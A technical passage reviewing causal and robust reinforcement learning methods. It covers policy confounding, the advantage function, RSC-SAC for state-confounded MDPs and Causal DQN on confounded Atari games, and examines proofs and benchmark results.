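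An agent can learn from different behaviour by using data from its own past. PPO is on-policy, meaning it learns only from data its current policy has just collected. DQN is off-policy and learns from a replay buffer, a store of earlier experience that includes the agent's wandering early in training. A full buffer drops its oldest experience, so a small buffer soon contains only the routes the agent has settled on.

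Random actions are another source. Suau and colleagues either let DQN keep exploring on 10% of steps or replaced 20% of PPO's actions with random ones.

| Training method | Frozen T-Maze | Key2Door | Diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| DQN, large buffer | Works | Works | Works |
| DQN, small buffer | Gets worse | Gets worse | Gets worse |
| DQN, small buffer, 10% exploration | Works | Fails | Improves |
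| PPO, 20% random actions | Works | Fails | Improves |

Noise probably fails in Key2Door because the agent starts close to the key. In the maze, a few random moves can put the agent in the wrong lane, but in Key2Door only a long run of them would take it down the corridor without the key. Enough noise also changes which policy is best, since a route along the edge of a cliff is only sensible for an agent that rarely moves at random. On a real machine, random actions may be unsafe.

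The large buffer may have worked partly because the training runs were short. The text gives its size as 100,000 experiences, the length of the whole maze run, so the agent would never have lost the experiences from its early exploration. A longer run might have brought the problem back. It is also unclear how large a buffer needs to be, because the legend of the same graph in Suau's thesis gives sizes of 200 and 20,000, while the text gives 10,000 and 100,000.

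A related remedy is to deliberately add unfamiliar states to training. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that train on a fixed set of situations and then face new ones. Training on extra states improved generalisation even when those states were irrelevant to the current task, but could also reduce accuracy.

### How the advantage function can weaken the habit

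Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, found that using the advantage, a common part of on-policy training, can also reduce policy confounding. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO adjust the probability of each action the agent tried, in proportion to a weight. The weight can be the action's Q-value, but it is more often the advantage, A = Q − V, where V is the average value of the agent's situation under its current policy. Engineers subtract V to make the updates less noisy.

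If the agent's representation leaves something out, V is an average over all the states that look the same to it. Suppose that a particular state and action make up a share p of the cases behind that average. Let Q be their value and Q̃ the average value of the other cases. Then

A = Q − [p · Q + (1 − p) · Q̃] = (1 − p) · (Q − Q̃)

The advantage therefore shrinks as a case becomes more common. In Suau's example from Key2Door, an agent beside the door moves right, onto the door. Reaching the door earns 1 with the key and 0 without it, and V averages over both cases.

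| Agent moves right at the door | Q-value | Advantage under a random policy | Advantage when the agent almost always has the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the key | 1 | 0.305 | 0.006 |
| Without the key | 0 | −0.695 | −0.994 |

Even an agent that moves at random has the key on 83% of its visits to this location. With Q-values as weights, each of those visits makes moving right more likely, with full weight, while failures have zero weight and so do not offset the increase. With advantages as weights, a failure makes moving right less likely and counts more than twice as much as a success.

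Once the agent almost always has the key, a failure counts about 166 times as much as a success. But failures hardly ever occur by then, so their large weight has little effect. The tiny weight on successes probably matters more at that stage, because routine cases then barely change the network and are less likely to erase what it learned earlier.

None of this would matter with unlimited data. Subtracting V leaves the average update unchanged, because raising one action's probability lowers the others by the same total amount. The benefit arises because training uses small batches. If one episode in 1,000 puts the agent in the wrong lane, a batch drawn from 32 episodes will miss such cases about 97% of the time, compared with 36% for a batch drawn from 1,024.

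### Results and limits of the advantage function

Suau trained agents with PPO and with REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method, in the same three grid worlds. With both methods, agents that learned from advantages performed well in training and evaluation. Agents that learned from Q-values did poorly in evaluation. Larger batches helped the Q-value agents in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze.

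PPO normally uses advantages, and normalisation probably explains why it still failed in *Bad Habits*. Common PPO software rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard spread, and Suau found that agents trained this way no longer did well in the Key2Door evaluation. If a batch contains only routine cases with advantages between −0.006 and 0.006, rescaling stretches those advantages to roughly −1 to 1, so the routine cases change the network as strongly as before.

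In the maze, the agent trained on advantages kept using the signal throughout. It also kept taking a variety of routes, while the Q-value agent settled on one for each colour, which makes it harder to tell why the first agent kept using the signal. Training on advantages may directly preserve the agent's use of the signal by giving less weight to routine cases, or it may only keep the agent from settling on one route, so that location never becomes a reliable substitute for the signal. Forcing both agents to follow the same routes could distinguish the two explanations.

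The formula also assumes that the agent estimates Q at least partly from the rewards that actually followed, which depend on the full state even if the agent's representation does not. If Q is estimated by a network that also ignores the key, it will assign the same value with and without the key, and the correction disappears. Suau does not claim that the resulting representations are guaranteed to be causal, and draws no conclusion about larger problems because all three grid worlds were built to expose policy confounding.

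## Robust state-confounded MDPs, which vary the hidden cause of a correlation

An agent can only learn from situations it encounters. A self-driving car, for example, can't make traffic heavy at midnight by varying its own driving. Ding and colleagues generate such missing combinations from data the agent has already collected. They model a shifted correlation as a change in a hidden common cause, and seek the policy that performs best under the worst such change.

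### Robust MDPs and the ball of transition rules

An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) has one transition rule. A robust MDP has an uncertainty set instead, which contains every rule close enough to the one in training. For each state s and action a, the set is

U(s, a) = { P : distance(P, P⁰(·|s, a)) ≤ σ }

where P⁰ is the training rule and σ is the radius. A policy's robust value is its lowest expected return under any rule in the set, and the best robust policy is the one that maximises this value. Unlike an attack on the observations, a change of rule alters the true next state.

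Suppose the distance is total variation. In training, the next scene is bright with heavy traffic 47.5% of the time, dark with light traffic 47.5% of the time, and one of the two mismatched combinations the remaining 5%. Reversing the correlation moves 90% of the probability, so σ must be at least 0.9.

For any scene, such as a lorry lying across the road, a ball that large also contains a rule that gives the scene 90% probability. Preparing for the whole ball therefore makes a policy too cautious.

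### A hidden cause inside the transition rule

The state-confounded MDP adds a hidden variable c, which takes a new value at each step from a distribution Pᶜ. Each part i of the next state then follows its own rule:

sᵢ′ ~ Pᵢ(·|s, a, c)

The reward depends only on the state and action. Averaging over c gives an ordinary transition rule, and any ordinary MDP can take this form. In the robust version, Pᶜ may be any distribution within distance σ of the training distribution, while the rules Pᵢ stay fixed.

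In the driving example, c could have four values: busy day, quiet night, quiet day and busy night. Moving 90% of the probability between them reverses the correlation, but it can't make a lorry block the road. The set of distributions over c is still a ball, but the fixed rules turn it into a much narrower set of changes to the road.

In the clinic example, age linked the treatment to its outcome, and assigning treatments at random would have removed that link. Here c links two parts of the state. Ding and colleagues point out that an agent can't fully remove this link by choosing actions, because how a car drives doesn't change the time of day or the crowd.

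### Does a best robust policy exist?

Ding and colleagues state a theorem that every robust state-confounded MDP has a policy that is best from every starting state. Such a policy may not exist when an attacker falsifies the agent's observations. In a robust state-confounded MDP, the agent sees the true state, so the proof can construct the policy backwards from the last step. The policy uses the action probabilities with the best worst-case result in each state, calculated from the values already found for the following step.

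However, the proof has a gap. It lets the worst-case distribution of c depend on the agent's current state, whereas the published definition uses one distribution for all states at each step.

Suppose that in state A the agent has to guess how a hidden coin landed, and in state B it wins if the coin shows tails. The coin may have any bias. An agent that starts in A should guess at random, which wins half the time. An agent with an even chance of starting in A or B should always guess heads in A, because it then wins half the time whatever the bias, while guessing at random could win as little as a quarter of the time. No policy is best in both cases, so the theorem requires that the worst-case distribution can differ freely between states.

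### The T/8 gap

A second theorem compares the two kinds of robustness over an episode of T steps. Let σ₁ be the radius of the robust MDP's ball and σ₂ the radius of the set of confounder distributions. If σ₂ is above 1/2, there are problems in which the best confounder-robust policy beats the best robust-MDP policy by at least T/8 in the worst case, whatever the value of σ₁.

The proof constructs such a problem with four states. Only the first move matters, because the state never changes afterwards. The agent receives a reward of 1 on the first step regardless.

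| First action | If c = 0 | If c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Earns 1 on every later step | Earns nothing more |
| 1 | Earns nothing more | Earns 1 on every later step |

In training, c is always 0. The robust MDP's adversary can move a share σ₁ of the probability to a worthless state after either action. This leaves action 0 with some chance of reward and action 1 with none, so action 0 is optimal in the robust MDP. The confounder-robust policy instead chooses each action with probability 1/2, because it uses a fact that the ball does not capture, which is that action 1 earns the reward exactly when action 0 fails.

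With T = 100 steps and σ₂ at 0.75, the coin toss earns 50.5 on average, whatever values c takes. Always choosing action 0 earns 25.75 in the worst case. The gap of 24.75 is well above T/8, which is 12.5.

The general gap in this problem is (T − 1)(σ₂ − 1/2), which is smaller than the required T/8 when σ₂ is only slightly above 1/2. For example, with T = 101 and σ₂ = 0.6, the gap is 10 and T/8 is 12.6. The published proof uses a distribution of c that lies inside the set only if σ₂ is at least 3/4. Letting c equal 1 in a quarter of training steps appears to repair the example.

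The theorem shows that a ball of transition rules can miss something important, but it applies to a constructed problem and a large shift. The coin toss also earns only about half the return available in training, where action 0 would earn 100. Because c is always 0 in training, the agent could not learn there what happens when c is 1. The theorem compares the best policies for a known model and does not cover how an agent would learn that model.

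### RSC-SAC: swapping one feature at a time

RSC-SAC is the practical algorithm. It builds on SAC (soft actor-critic), which learns from stored experience, and it approximates a change in the hidden cause without estimating the cause itself. For each training batch, RSC-SAC does the following:

1. It selects a share β of the stored steps and picks one feature of each state at random.
2. It replaces that feature with the value from another state in the batch.
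3. It predicts the next state and reward for the altered state with a learned causal model.
4. It trains the policy on the mixture of altered and unaltered steps.

To replace feature i of a state s, the algorithm looks for the state k that maximises

(sᵢ − kᵢ)² / Σⱼ≠ᵢ (sⱼ − kⱼ)²

The chosen state differs a lot in feature i and little in everything else. Take three states with two features each:

| State | Brightness | Traffic |
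|---|---|---|
| The state to alter | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Candidate A | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Candidate B | 0.3 | 0.7 |

For brightness, candidate A scores 0.8²/0.7² = 1.3 and candidate B scores 0.6²/0.1² = 36. The algorithm takes B's brightness, which gives the state (0.3, 0.8), a busy road in poor light. For traffic, A scores 0.7²/0.8² = 0.77 and B scores 0.1²/0.6² = 0.03. The algorithm takes A's traffic, which gives the state (0.9, 0.1), an almost empty road in daylight. Both combinations are rare in training.

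The preference for similar states helps keep the result plausible. But the formula depends on the features' units, because a feature with a large numerical range can dominate the sum.

### Predicting what would happen next

After a swap, the recorded outcome may no longer be right, so RSC-SAC discards it and predicts a new one. For example, emptying the road should change the reward, but changing the brightness should not.

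The model contains a causal graph, stored as a table of zeros and ones. Each row is a feature of the current state or action, and each column is a feature of the next state or the reward. A 1 lets the input in that row influence the output in that column. In the smallest driving tasks, with 12 state features and 2 action features, the table has 14 rows and 13 columns, so the graph has 182 possible arrows. The graph for the largest robot task has 12,654 possible arrows.

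An encoder processes each input separately, so information from different inputs can't mix before it reaches the table. The training loss is the error in the predicted next state and reward, plus a penalty on the number of arrows. An arrow stays only if it reduces the prediction error by more than the penalty it adds.

Like DBC, the model can't distinguish brightness from traffic if the two always coincide, and the policy would then learn the wrong thing from the swapped data. The experiments were probably easier because the causal features also varied on their own. For example, a robot moves a cube without changing its colour, so the data show that position matters separately from colour.

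In the cube task, Ding and colleagues compared data generated with and without the graph. The swaps mixed the colours in both cases, but the cubes' positions stayed realistic only with the graph and no longer followed the original distribution without it.

This approach is a form of counterfactual data augmentation. MoCoDA, an earlier method of this kind, relies on the fact that objects often don't affect each other at a given moment. If a robot arm is out of reach of a cup, MoCoDA can combine the cup's movement in one recording with the arm's movement in another. MoCoDA needs to know which objects are independent at each moment, while RSC-SAC swaps first and then uses its model to predict the consequences.

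### Eight tasks with a reversed correlation

Ding and colleagues built eight tasks to test the method, four in the driving simulator Carla and four in Robosuite, which simulates robot arms.

| Task | Training | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Many vehicles by day, none in the evening | The reverse |
| Behavior | The other car speeds up and overtakes | It slows down and blocks the way |
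| Crossing | Pedestrians obey the traffic light | They cross on red |
| CarType | Trucks are slow, motorcycles fast | The reverse |
| Lift | Green cube on the left, red on the right | The reverse |
| Stack | Cube and plate on the same side | On opposite sides |
| Wipe | The slant of the dirty strip matches the side the cube is on | The reverse match |
| Door | A near door has a low handle, a far door a high one | The reverse |

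In Brightness, CarType, Lift and Wipe, one of the two correlated features is irrelevant to the task. In the other four tasks, both features matter and the agent must handle a new combination of them. For instance, a robot opening a door needs to know where the door is and how high the handle is.

The comparison included ordinary SAC and six methods built on it. RMDP-G and RMDP-U add Gaussian and uniform noise, respectively, to the states during training. ATLA trains against a learned attacker, DBC learns features by bisimulation, and Active seeks out transitions that the agent is uncertain about. MoCoDA uses an estimated causal graph in place of the true one. In the table of shifted-test results, a score of 1 equals ordinary SAC's reward in the training environment.

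| Task | SAC | RMDP-G | RMDP-U | MoCoDA | ATLA | DBC | Active | RSC-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| Behavior | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 1.02 |
| Crossing | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 1.04 |
| CarType | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 1.03 |
| Lift | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.98 |
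| Stack | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| Wipe | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Door | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.61 |

RSC-SAC had the highest score on every task, and on five of them it did about as well as SAC without any shift. On Behavior, no other method scored above 0.16. RSC-SAC's lowest score was 0.61 on Door, where ATLA was the only other method to score above 0.10.

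Some of the robust methods did worse than ordinary SAC. On Crossing, SAC scored 0.81, ATLA 0.61 and RMDP-G 0.47. Ding and colleagues suggest that training on samples from an uncertainty set can harm a policy when the real shift lies outside that set. But ATLA helped somewhat on Wipe and Door, so protection against small perturbations can be useful against a shifted correlation.

Two of the baselines, DBC and MoCoDA, are weak comparisons because they never learned the tasks well. In the training environment, DBC scored only 0.01 on Door and 0.12 on Stack, so its failures in the shifted tests are little evidence of how it handles correlations. MoCoDA scored between 0.41 and 0.79 in training, perhaps because it used an estimated graph.

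RSC-SAC lost little performance in the training environments by being robust. It scored between 0.92 and 1.06 there, although it learned more slowly than SAC. The coin toss in the theorem, by contrast, gives up half the return. RSC-SAC can avoid such a loss in most of these tasks because a single policy can do well both before and after the shift.

### Which parts of the method matter

Ding and colleagues removed one part of RSC-SAC at a time and repeated the shifted tests on three tasks.

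| Version | Lift | Behavior | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| No causal graph | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| No predicted outcome | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| No confounder distribution | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.96 |

Without a predicted outcome, the altered state keeps its old next state and reward. This assumes that the swapped feature has no effect, which is true of a cube's colour but not its position. Predicting the outcome without the graph was hardly better. Every reduced version still beat ordinary SAC on all three tasks, so even crude alterations of the data helped.

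To test whether the method succeeds simply because it makes the policy use fewer inputs, the experimenters trained SAC with a penalty on the weights in the first layer of its networks. The penalty helped in tasks with an irrelevant feature, but not in tasks like Door, where the robot needs both features.

Results were good when the share of altered data, β, was between about 20% and 70%. At 1%, the policy was much like ordinary SAC, and above 80% it got worse both with and without the shift.

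### Limits

The tests closely match the training method. Ding and colleagues designed the tasks around correlations that are obvious to people, and most of the shifted tests reverse a single pairing. The training method swaps one feature between states, which produces much the same combinations. A real change, such as a festival, might alter traffic, parking, pedestrians and street lighting at once.

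The states were also short lists of 12 to 110 numbers, with separate entries for features such as brightness or position. Images have no such entries, so swapping one pixel between two photographs would not turn day into night. Ding and colleagues suggest that generative models could first separate an image into meaningful features, but they did not test this.

Some swaps break true causal links. Suppose a robot is holding a cube, and the algorithm replaces the cube's height with the height from another step. The cube now hangs in the air away from the gripper, which is physically impossible. The selection formula makes such cases less likely but can't prevent them, because it measures only numerical similarity.

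The method gives little protection against strong noise. In Lift, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 reduced SAC's score to 0.77 and RSC-SAC's to 0.94, but at 0.1, SAC scored 0.46 and RSC-SAC 0.44.

### Independent tests

*Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues, 2024) tested the RSC method on robot tasks in which the agent learns only from recordings. In one task, a robot had to lift a chosen cube out of four. The cubes were always in a line in the recordings but scattered at random in the test, and RSC did poorly. In a second task, the robot had to push two cubes, with no shift between the recordings and the test. Training on RSC's altered data led to worse performance than training without augmentation.

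They attribute the failures to swaps that broke true causal links and to a learned model that wasn't guaranteed to be causal. The tests used only recorded data, where an agent can't correct a bad prediction by trying the action, so the failures don't contradict the results from agents that learn while acting. But the failures do suggest that the method needs more than a good selection formula.

Their own method, CAIAC, measures how much the robot can affect each object at a given moment:

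C(s) = I(next state of the object; action | present state s)

I is mutual information, which is zero if the robot's choice of action makes no difference to the object. When I is below a threshold, CAIAC replaces the object's present and next states with a pair from another recording. Both states come from real data, so no model has to predict the outcome.

In a simulated kitchen with objects in unfamiliar positions, a robot trained with CAIAC opened the microwave in 75% of attempts, compared with 1% without augmentation and 7% with CoDA, the predecessor of MoCoDA. The robot never opened the hinged cabinet under any of the three training methods. CAIAC assumes that objects rarely affect one another, so it would be a poor choice for traffic, where one car's braking changes what the next car does.

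*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) made a broader comparison, reimplementing 17 robust methods, including RSC-SAC and a version of RSC for recorded data. Laixi Shi worked on both this benchmark and the original method, so the test is only partly independent. Across 220 test conditions, the average lead of robust methods over standard ones shrank from 10.3 points under the mildest shifts to 5.1 under the strongest. Those conditions changed factors such as gravity, friction and motor strength, so the averages are weak evidence about how the methods handle spurious correlations, which a separate door task tests.

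In further tests of individual shifts, methods did not reliably do best on the kind of shift they were designed for. Chen, Hu and colleagues describe the benchmark's version of RSC-SAC as altering only the features that the graph marks as non-causal for the reward, whereas the original picks any feature at random. With this restriction, the method avoids some impossible states, but it can't create new combinations of two features that both matter, and Door requires such combinations. Chen, Hu and colleagues also extended the method to a racing game with image observations, altering only 5% of the training data.

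### Later methods

*Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar restriction, swapping only the features that a learned table marks as having no direct effect on the reward. This could go wrong in a task like CartPole, where the pole's speed affects only later rewards. A safer rule would swap only features that are not ancestors of the reward.

The state-confounded MDP covers only some of the confounding modeled in *BECAUSE* (2024), a method for learning from recorded data. *BECAUSE* includes hidden causes that link the state to the recorded action, as well as causes that link both to the next state.

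*Causal Policy Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts SAC to adjust for hidden confounders with the back-door criterion. Its algorithm, DoSAC, earned a return of about 2,252 on the four-legged robot Ant, compared with 1,553 for SAC. On a simulated humanoid, DoSAC earned 2,361 and SAC earned 1,079. Stronger confounding lowered every method's returns, but DoSAC's fell least.

An agent could also try to work out which shift has happened instead of preparing for the worst one. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) treats each shift as an intervention on a causal model. As the agent acts, it updates its estimate of both the hidden state and the environment it is in. For a fixed number of steps, the value function keeps the mathematical form that standard planning algorithms for partly observed problems rely on. A car planning this way could notice the crowds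 near the concert hall and stop assuming that darkness means empty roads, if its causal model included events like concerts.

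## Causal DQN, which learns from records with hidden confounders

*Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (Gasse, Grasset and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that learns from recordings of human drivers, who see more of the street than its camera captures. The drivers brake for a pedestrian waiting to cross, who enters the camera's view only afterwards. A naive learner could infer that braking makes pedestrians appear, and that the safest policy is never to brake.

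The hidden cause here links the recorded action to its outcome, as age did in the clinic, and not two parts of the state.

### A coin that the learner cannot see

Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin u in each round and gives a reward of 1 if the player's action matches the coin, and 0 otherwise. The recorded player can see the coin and matches it 90% of the time. The learner receives the player's actions and rewards, but not the coin.

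In 90% of the rounds where the player chose action 1, the coin had landed on 1, so E[R | a = 1] is 0.9. The learner doesn't see the coin, so if it plays action 1 itself, it wins half the time, and E[R | do(a = 1)] is 0.5. A learner that uses the recorded average as its estimate will therefore predict almost twice the reward it will get.

More records of the same kind don't help, because a different machine could have produced them. If a machine paid out in 90% of rounds whatever the player did, and the player picked actions at random, the records would look the same, but action 1 really would earn 0.9. More rounds would only measure the 0.9 more precisely.

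As in the clinic, hidden confounders can make the worse action look better. Gasse and colleagues give the example of a door with two buttons and a light that is red 60% of the time. Button A opens the door when the light is red, and button B opens it when the light is green. A colour-blind learner should press A, which works 60% of the time, while B works 40%. But suppose the learner learns from records of someone who sees the colours and presses A on 90% of red lights and 40% of green ones. In those records, the door opens on 77% of A presses and 80% of B presses.

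If the watched person also reported the colour of the light, the learner could hold it constant and recover the right answer with the back-door method. Sometimes a rough substitute for the confounder is available. For example, da Costa Cunha and colleagues suggest using a patient's other illnesses as a proxy for frailty. But *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) warns that the proxies available in practice often don't meet the required conditions.

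### Bounds instead of an estimate

Partial identification, which the economist Charles Manski developed, gives the range of effects that are consistent with the records. For the coin, the effect of action 1 splits into two parts:

E[R | do(a = 1)] = P(a = 1) · E[R | a = 1] + P(a ≠ 1) · (what action 1 would have earned in the other rounds)

The records supply every quantity except the last, which must lie between 0 and 1 because every reward does. The lower bound is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.45, and the upper bound is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95. The true value, 0.5, is near the bottom of this range.

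For the door, the range is 54% to 84% for A and 24% to 94% for B. The ranges overlap, as they always will without further assumptions. B's upper bound includes every press of A, as if B would have worked each time. A's lower bound includes only the presses of A that worked, so it can never exceed B's upper bound.

Bounds of this kind therefore can't prove that one action is better than another, so the learner needs a rule for choosing between overlapping ranges. Picking the highest lower bound gives A, which is correct, while picking the highest upper bound gives B.

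The lower-bound rule can go wrong too. Suppose the watched person ignores the light and presses B 90% of the time out of habit. The records then have no confounding, and their plain averages correctly favour A, 60% to 40%. But the lower bounds are 0.1 × 60% = 6% for A and 0.9 × 40% = 36% for B, so a cautious learner would choose B.

The learner can narrow the range by trying the buttons itself. In one example from Gasse and colleagues, it presses each button ten times and, by bad luck, the door opens five times for each. The records show that A must work at least 54% of the time, so the learner raises its estimate for A from 50% to 54% and prefers A. They built this constraint into a model with a hidden variable, which they fitted to the records and the learner's own trials together. On the door problem and another small one, it learned faster than both a model that ignored the records and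 one that treated them as the learner's own trials.

Another way to narrow the range is to assume a limit on the confounder's influence. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) studies such a limit, usually written Γ, which is the largest factor by which the hidden variable can change the odds that the recorded player takes an action. In the coin example, those odds are 9 to 1 when the coin lands on 1 and 1 to 9 when it doesn't, so Γ would have to be at least 81.

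Even a small Γ leads to wide bounds if it applies at every step, because a factor of 1.5 at each of ten decisions can compound to about 58. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that such bounds become uninformative after more than a few decisions. Namkoong and colleagues instead assumed that only one decision in the sequence is confounded. In simulations of sepsis treatment and of support for autistic children, their bounds were tight enough to choose between policies.

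### The causal Bellman equation

*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) extends the bounds to long sequences of decisions without assuming any limit on the confounder's influence. It bounds the value of the best policy, building on *Causal Eligibility Traces for Confounding Robust Off-Policy Evaluation* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025), which bounded the value of a policy chosen in advance.

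The setting is the confounded Markov decision process. At each step, the environment draws a hidden variable u. A demonstrator, the agent that produces the records, chooses its action based on both the state s and u, and u can also affect the reward and the next state. The learner observes everything except u, and its policy must choose actions based on s alone.

The ordinary Bellman equation defines an action's Q-value as its expected reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The causal version splits the Q-value in the same way as the coin's reward:

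Q_low(s, a) = P(a|s) · [ R(s, a) + γ · E max Q_low(s′, a′) ]  
 + (1 − P(a|s)) · [ r_min + γ · min over s′ of max Q_low(s′, a′) ]

P(a|s) is how often the demonstrator takes action a in state s. The first bracket uses the rewards and next states recorded when the demonstrator took a. The second covers the times it took another action, on the assumption that a would have earned the lowest possible reward, r_min, and led to the worst of all states. Replacing the worst reward and state with the best ones gives an upper bound.

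The true optimal Q-values can't fall below the right-hand side, because the equation replaces only the unknown part with its worst possible value. Each application of the equation also shrinks the difference between any two sets of Q-values by at least the factor γ, so repeated application converges to a single answer. The published proof also includes the claim that each application lowers any set of Q-values. This is false for values that start too low, but it is true of the optimal Q-values, and the proof requires only that case.

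A single round of the coin game gives 0.45 again. If the game goes on forever with γ = 0.99, the lower bound is 45 and the upper bound is 95. The true value is 50, but a learner that trusts the recorded averages would expect 90.

The lower bound can become almost useless if the environment contains one very bad state. Suppose there is a dead end somewhere that pays nothing and has no exit. The coin game never leads there in the records, but nothing rules out that an action the player did not take would have. The bound then solves

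Q = 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.99 × Q) + 0.5 × 0

which gives 0.89 instead of 45. Any environment where an agent can crash has such a state, so the exact bound is likely to be extremely loose in practice.

A loose bound may still rank the actions sensibly. The second bracket is the same number W for every state and action, so the equation can be rewritten as

Q_low(s, a) = W + P(a|s) · (first bracket − W)

An action therefore scores well if it led to good results and the demonstrator took it often. This is largely imitation, weighted by how well each action turned out. It works well when the demonstrator is skilled, but if the demonstrator has a bad habit, the method repeats it, as in the door example.

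### From the equation to an algorithm

Causal DQN trains a deep Q-network to approximate the lower bound:

1. The demonstrator acts in the environment, and the algorithm stores each state, action, reward and next state.
2. The algorithm draws a random batch of stored steps.
3. For the action the demonstrator took, the training target is the usual DQN one, calculated from the recorded reward and next state.
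4. For every other action, the target is r_min plus the discounted value of the worst next state.
5. The network adjusts its Q-values for all the actions towards these targets.

The algorithm doesn't need to estimate P(a|s), because averaging the targets over many stored steps accounts for it automatically. In 100 rounds of the coin game, the player chooses action 1 about 50 times and wins 45 of them. The target for action 1 is therefore 1 in those 45 rounds and 0 in the other 55, which averages to 0.45.

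Finding the worst next state is impossible when the states are game screens, so the algorithm draws some states at random and uses the one with the lowest estimated value. If the worst state makes up 1% of the data, 100 random draws will miss it about 37% of the time. The result can then be higher than the true lower bound, and the guarantee no longer holds. Missing rare, very bad states probably helps the agent learn, though, because the exact minimum would pull every value down, as the dead end did.

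The learner queries a live demonstrator instead of working from a fixed set of records. The detailed version of the algorithm also replaces some of the demonstrator's actions with random ones, so that every action gets tried, as the convergence theorem requires. A hospital with only old patient files could not collect data this way.

### Confounded Pong

In the video game Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a game ends when one side has 21 points. Li and colleagues used a demonstrator that sees the whole screen and has learned to send the ball where the opponent can't reach it. The learner's screen has a grey mask over the opponent and the score.

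The demonstrator tends to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so centre shots look much better in the records than they are. A learner that valued centre shots this highly would hit the ball straight back to an opponent waiting in the middle.

Three versions of DQN lost almost every point, with average scores between −20.8 and −20.4. One learned from its own play on the masked screen. The other two learned from the demonstrator's play, one of them with an LSTM for memory. Causal DQN scored 21.0, slightly above the demonstrator's 20.8. It learned to follow the ball and place it in either corner, where the computer opponent could not return it.

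The theorem doesn't strictly cover this game. It assumes that the environment draws the hidden variable afresh at each step, but the opponent's paddle moves gradually, so its current position largely determines the next one.

### Results on twelve games

Li and colleagues ran their experiment on twelve Atari games, a standard collection of old video games, with five random seeds and a million training steps each. They repeated the experiment with a second, mostly stronger demonstrator. In the table, "Best DQN" is the highest score among the three versions of DQN in the first experiment.

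| Game | First demonstrator | Best DQN | Causal DQN | Second demonstrator | Causal DQN with second demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 232 | 59 | 283 | 2,148 | 463 |
| Asterix | 3,081 | 650 | 2,587 | 250,182 | 586 |
| Boxing | 89 | −0.6 | 72 | 100 | −17 |
| Breakout | 219 | 4.9 | 131 | 771 | 408 |
| ChopperCommand | 1,280 | 1,192 | 1,658 | 21,682 | 5,410 |
| Gopher | 5,481 | 752 | 7,327 | 3,719 | 4,008 |
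| KungFuMaster | 35,400 | 13,674 | 44,196 | 46,046 | 39,222 |
| MsPacman | 2,317 | 1,192 | 1,748 | 4,538 | 2,347 |
| Pong | 20.8 | −20.4 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Qbert | 4,421 | 323 | 4,459 | 23,484 | 15,136 |
| RoadRunner | 16,561 | 1,168 | 27,414 | 56,056 | 49,482 |
| Seaquest | 1,412 | 282 | 980 | 1,797 | 1,350 |

With the first demonstrator, Causal DQN beat every baseline on all twelve games and beat the demonstrator on seven. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, it averaged 1.04, while the best baseline averaged 0.13.

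With the second demonstrator, the average was 0.55, and Causal DQN lost to some baselines on two games. In Boxing, the mask hid the right half of the ring, where the second demonstrator fights, so the learner had no useful examples in the part it could see. When Li and colleagues masked the left half instead, Causal DQN reached the maximum score of 100. They suspect that in Asterix the demonstrator varied its choice among several good actions, which a learner with one fixed action per state can't represent well.

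The baselines also had little time to learn. Li and colleagues report that the DQN learning from its own play usually starts to improve after about three million steps, but the experiment ran for only about one million. The results therefore show that Causal DQN learns much faster, but they don't show that ordinary learning fails on these games.

### Easy masks and missing baselines

Li and colleagues chose the masks by finding which parts of the screen influenced the demonstrator, then hiding those that a human player could do without, such as the score, the remaining lives or the radar in ChopperCommand. Every game therefore had a good policy that ignores the hidden information, though the demonstrator's play still had to reveal that policy. With real confounders, such a policy may not exist. For example, if a doctor chooses a drug based on an allergy missing from the patient's file, there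 may be no good way to choose without knowing about the allergy.

The experiments also don't separate the effects of confounding from those of poor coverage, a more ordinary problem. Skilled demonstrators rarely take bad actions, so a DQN trained on their data has few examples of the results of those actions and may overestimate their value. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues treat confounding and poor coverage as separate problems. Conservative training addresses poor coverage by lowering the estimated values of actions that are rare in the data, and causal adjustment addresses confounding.

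Causal DQN assigns a low value to every action the demonstrator did not take, so it guards against both hidden confounders and poor coverage of actions in the records. In six of the games, the mask hides only the score and the remaining lives, which seem unlikely to confound much. Yet on Breakout, one of those six, the DQN without memory that learned from the demonstrator scored 1.2, which is less than random play. Poor coverage is a more plausible explanation for this result than the hidden score and lives, although the demonstrator also had colour vision and memory.

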